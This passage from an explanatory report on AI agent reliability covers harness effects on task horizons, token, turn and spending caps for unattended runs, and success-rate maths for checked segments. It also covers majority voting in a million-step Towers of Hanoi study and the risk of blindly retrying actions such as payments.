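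In some comparisons, the harness made little difference. METR (2026) compared its own harnesses, one of them a very simple loop, with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Neither product seemed to give Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 a longer time horizon. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in success, the choice of model 2.7% and the choice of harness 0.3%.

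Such percentages of variance understate how much the model and the harness matter. If one harness succeeds on 45% of tasks and another on 55%, the choice between them explains only 1% of the variance, because individual results, each a success or a failure, vary a great deal with either harness. In the same experiment, the model Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two.

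Other comparisons show larger effects. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that the choice of harness can change a model's score by more than 10% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. More elaborate harnesses aren't always better. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), where agents run a simulated company for 500 days, Claude Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code than in a minimal harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Codex. Both models took far fewer turns per simulated day in the commercial harnesses.

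The kind of task probably explains some of the disagreement. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) found that its harness helped most when an agent had to track several interdependent things over a long run, and less when the difficulty lay in a single step. Most of METR's tasks need little accumulated information, so a simple loop may be enough. The harness can also greatly increase token use. On 17 tasks involving games, it raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's average from 10.7 million tokens per task to 34.3 million, though it lowered Claude Opus 4.7's.

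The effect of a harness also depends on the model. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites earlier work in which weaker models were more sensitive to the choice of harness. It also reports that one model gained 22.6 points when trained in Codex but only 0.6 when trained in Qwen Code, the harness made for it, presumably because it had already learned to use Qwen Code well. A harness can therefore look good partly because the model is familiar with it.

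No single percentage can describe how much of a task horizon is due to the model and how much to the harness. Suppose a weaker model has a horizon of one hour in a plain harness and three hours in an elaborate one, while a stronger model has a horizon of eight hours in either. Switching to the stronger model multiplies the horizon by eight in the plain harness but by less than three in the elaborate one. Switching to the elaborate harness triples the weaker model's horizon but doesn't change the stronger model's.

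Anthropic saw something similar when it built web applications. With Claude Opus 4.5, its harness divided the work into short stages with a check after each. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed the stages, and the agent that wrote the code still worked coherently for more than two hours. The separate checking agent was still worth using for work at the edge of the model's ability, but no longer for easier work.

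The compiler and the attack on HAWK also depended on ways to find mistakes that were not part of the model or the harness. Agents could check the compiler against GCC, which already existed, and test the attack by running it on a computer. With the same model and harness, an agent could have a much shorter horizon on a job that offers no comparable way to find its mistakes.

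## Choosing a limit for an unattended run

Someone who leaves an agent to work alone has to decide when it should stop. Most harnesses offer several kinds of cap, and each one limits something different:

| Cap | What it limits | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per request | The text the model reads at once | The number of requests, because the harness can compact the history and continue |
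| Total tokens | All the text the model reads and writes | Time spent waiting for slow tools |
| Turns | The number of model responses | The length of each response and the number of steps in it |
| Clock time | How long the user waits | Tokens and spending, especially with many subagents |
| Spending | The price of the model's tokens | Clock time, and anything the agent buys |

Harnesses count total tokens in different ways. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens. After 100 turns the history is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 10 million, because it rereads the history on every turn. Inspect counts all 10 million by default, according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*. The guide's example cap of 512,000 tokens would stop this agent after about 22 turns, with only 44,000 tokens in its window. The budget in Anthropic's *Task budgets* counts each piece of text once, so it would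 record 200,000 tokens after 100 turns. That budget is also only advisory, because the model uses a countdown to pace itself but can overshoot. Anthropic recommends measuring how many tokens typical tasks use and starting with a budget that covers 99% of them.

A cap on turns has to leave room for the agent's final report. In Anthropic's agent software, if a run reaches the cap before the agent writes its report, the run ends with an error and no final response.

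A run can also go slightly over its spending cap. In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) gave an agent a market research job with a 10-cent cap. The agent spent 12 cents because the harness checks the total only between requests, and by then it had made 11 tool calls and written nothing. The harness paused the run and kept its files and history, so when Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent carried on and finished for $1.83. This cap covers only the model's tokens, so it wouldn't stop an agent that runs a shop from ordering too much stock.

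None of these caps limits the chance of a wrong result, so an agent can stay within all of them and still report the wrong balance. A tighter cap can make success less likely, because a run that hits a limit has usually not finished. An agent that makes one error per thousand steps completes 61% of 500-step tasks, but stopping it after 500 steps of a 700-step task guarantees failure.

### From a success rate to a run length

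A better starting point is the success rate the job requires. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. An agent that makes one error per thousand steps has a 99% horizon of only 10 steps. To complete 700 steps with 99% success, it could make only one error per 70,000 steps.

Users rarely know an agent's error rate per step, so they may start from a published 50% horizon instead. METR's curve gives the horizon at any other success rate s:

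horizon at s = h × (1/s − 1)^(1/b)

As before, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. The table applies this to a 50% horizon of 40 hours, using the steepness of two older models, and compares the results with a constant hazard:

| Required success | Constant hazard | As steep as GPT-5's curve | As steep as Claude Opus 4.6's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
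| 80% | 13 hours | 7 hours | 4 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 2.7 hours | 1 hour |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 9 minutes | 70 seconds |

The three 99% horizons differ by a factor of 30 even though the 50% horizon is the same in each case, so a 50% horizon is a poor guide for someone who needs 99% reliability.

METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, while its January suite had 228 tasks in total. If the tasks were too similar, they might not include the kind that the agent fails in real use. The measurement would also require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be broken or wrongly scored. If 2% were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

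The figure of 300 is also useful when testing an agent on one's own job. An agent that fails 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, so 300 clean runs are fairly good evidence that an agent fails less often than that. This holds only if the test runs resemble the real ones and someone checks every result.

### Fourteen segments with a check after each

Dividing the work and checking each part can make a long run far more reliable. Take a task of 700 steps and an agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time. Without any checks, it succeeds about half the time:

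0.999^700 = 0.496

Now divide the task into 14 segments of 50 steps. The agent gets a segment right with probability 0.999^50, or 0.951, and wrong with probability 0.049. After each segment, a perfect check finds any error, and the agent can go back to the start of that segment and try once more. A segment then fails only if both attempts fail:

(1 − 0.049²)^14 = 0.967

If the check misses a fifth of bad segments, a segment succeeds either at the first attempt or when the check catches the error and the retry works:

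(0.951 + 0.049 × 0.8 × 0.951)^14 = 0.85

| Arrangement | Success | Average steps, including retries |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 50% | 700 |
| Perfect check at the end, one retry of the whole task | 75% | about 1,050 |
| 14 segments, perfect checks, one retry each | 97% | about 730 |
| 14 segments, checks that miss a fifth of errors, one retry each | 85% | about 730 |

With short segments, an error means redoing 50 steps instead of 700. If the checks were perfect, the task would succeed 99% of the time with either fifty segments of 14 steps or the original fourteen segments and a second retry for each.

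Shorter segments and more retries don't help much when the check misses errors. If it misses a share m of bad segments and the unchecked run succeeds with probability s, the success rate can't exceed s^m. Here s is 0.496 and m is 0.2, so the maximum is 87%. To reach 99%, the check would have to catch about 98.6% of bad segments.

An imperfect check also changes how runs fail. With perfect checks, 3% of runs fail, and all of them stop at a segment the agent couldn't get right, so the user knows about the problem. With the weaker check, about 2% of runs stop this way and 13% finish with an unnoticed error.

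All these figures assume that every step has the same chance of error, that the agent can completely undo a failed segment, and that a retry is as likely to work as a first attempt. The last assumption is often too optimistic, since GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of METR's tasks near its horizon. If only half of the retries worked, success with perfect checks would be 71% instead of 97%.

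The calculation also leaves out false alarms. A check that catches every error but rejects 5% of good segments would lower success from 97% to 88%, because some runs would use up their only retry on work that was already right. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a formula for the related case in which a new attempt replaces every flagged answer:

change in correct answers = N × (πR − (1 − π)D)

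N is the number of flagged answers, and π is the share of them that are wrong. R is the share of those wrong answers that the retry fixes, and D is the share of the right ones that it breaks. If attempts are independent, retrying helps whenever flagged answers are wrong more often than the model's answers in general. But the gain can be tiny. A model that got about 28% of 1,319 questions right got only 8 more right by retrying flagged answers, which could easily be chance.

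Real checks are often weak. Chen and colleagues cite findings that a substantial share of the reported successes on SWE-bench came from weak tests or from answers in the training data. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes weak checks from checks that didn't run properly or ran on the wrong version of the work. When a check didn't run properly or ran on the wrong version, the harness should repeat it without changing the work. But repeating a check until it passes increases the chance of accepting bad work. If a check randomly passes a bad segment one time in five, there is a 49% chance that it will pass that segment at least once in three tries.

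### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, divided a task as finely as possible, making every segment a single step. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier tests, models that had to write out the whole solution mostly succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

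Meyerson and colleagues made separate calls to the model for each move. The prompt contained the procedure for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but none of the earlier history. The model wrote the next move and the new position.

Instead of checking each answer against the right one, the system took a vote. It asked the same question repeatedly until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If the model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, which is the worst case, then the chance of getting all s steps right is

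P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

For a model that is right on 99.9% of steps, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing the puzzle, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. A task of a billion steps would need a lead of only four. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total compute grows in proportion to s × ln(s), only slightly faster than s.

Voting would cost much more if each call covered more steps, because whole answers have to match. If the model made one error per hundred steps, calls of 500 steps would cost roughly 150 times as much in total as calls of one step.

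The system also threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than about 700 tokens. About 10% of the long answers were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones, usually because the model had become confused and kept repeating the same reasoning.

The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't think before answering, and made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. This was a single run, but the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the third round of voting, as the formula predicts. One move took 18 rounds because the model kept misreading which disk was on top of a peg. If it had misread the peg more often than not, the wrong move would probably have won.

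The same method would work for the account with 1,000 entries, because each balance depends only on the previous balance and the next entry. At one error per thousand entries, requiring a two-vote lead for each balance would raise the chance of getting the whole account right from 37% to 99.9%, and would take about 2,000 short calls.

Most work is much less convenient than this puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the procedure, so the model never had to work out what to do. They acknowledge that a short script could also have solved the puzzle, but their aim was to test the model's reliability. Every move had exactly one right answer that fitted in a line or two, so the system could compare votes directly. Two correct repairs to a program, by contrast, would rarely match word for word.

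The errors also have to vary from one attempt to the next. In two passes over 10,000 random moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong twice. Errors don't vary this way in the checkers puzzle that Pushkin and Abbé used. With voting on each move, o4-mini solved it 76% of the time with 11 checkers on each side but only 16% with 12. Different models tended to fail on different moves, so voting across several models might help.

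### Dividing tasks that have no fixed procedure

Meyerson and colleagues also tried letting the model divide the task itself. It split multiplications into simpler problems, with both the splits and the answers chosen by vote. With enough votes, it got every five-digit multiplication right and about 95% of six-digit ones, though these are still problems with a single right answer.

More recent systems divide less regular work. *TaReD* (2026) has an agent explore a large collection of tools until it knows enough to divide the task into stages, then divide each stage until the pieces are simple enough to carry out. *OneDayAgent* (2026) splits everyday requests into an ordered list of subtasks and keeps the original request as their shared goal. In both systems the division can be wrong, and voting on it is harder because several plans may be good.

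Even if every segment passes its check, the segments may not fit together. Two pieces of a program can each pass their own tests but expect dates in different formats. Suppose each join between segments has a 1% chance of a mismatch that no check catches. With 14 segments and 13 joins, success falls from 97% to 85%. With 50 shorter segments, it falls from 99% to about 61%. Shorter segments are better only if the joins are reliable, as they are in the Towers of Hanoi, where the position of the disks contains everything the next call needs.

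### When retrying is unsafe

Checking each segment is less useful when errors show up late. If a mistake isn't found until five segments later, the agent has to redo 300 steps, and the chance of a new error during the repair is 26% instead of 5%. Some work, such as choosing a research direction, has no easy check, and having an expert review every segment could cost as much as doing the work.

Retrying can also do harm if the first attempt had effects outside the agent's files. Suppose an agent sends a payment and the connection drops before the bank replies. The payment may have gone through, so sending it again could pay the bill twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested this kind of failure on simulated business tasks, such as activating a customer's account. Agents that retried without checking repeated the action in 20% of runs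 when faults were mild and 72% when they were severe. Checking first whether the action had already happened cut these rates to 0% and 20%. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) reports a much smaller test in which retrying blindly fixed none of 16 failures, while checking first fixed all of them.

Failing to find the payment doesn't prove that a retry is safe, because the bank may still be processing it. *RetryBench* (2026) gives two conditions that would justify a retry. Either the agent has proof that the first attempt had no effect and can't take effect later, or the service guarantees that it will treat a repeated request with the same identifying key as the same request. If neither holds, the agent should stop and ask.

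Some actions, such as sending an email to a customer, can't be undone. A segment should therefore end just before such an action, so that the check comes while the agent can still correct its work.
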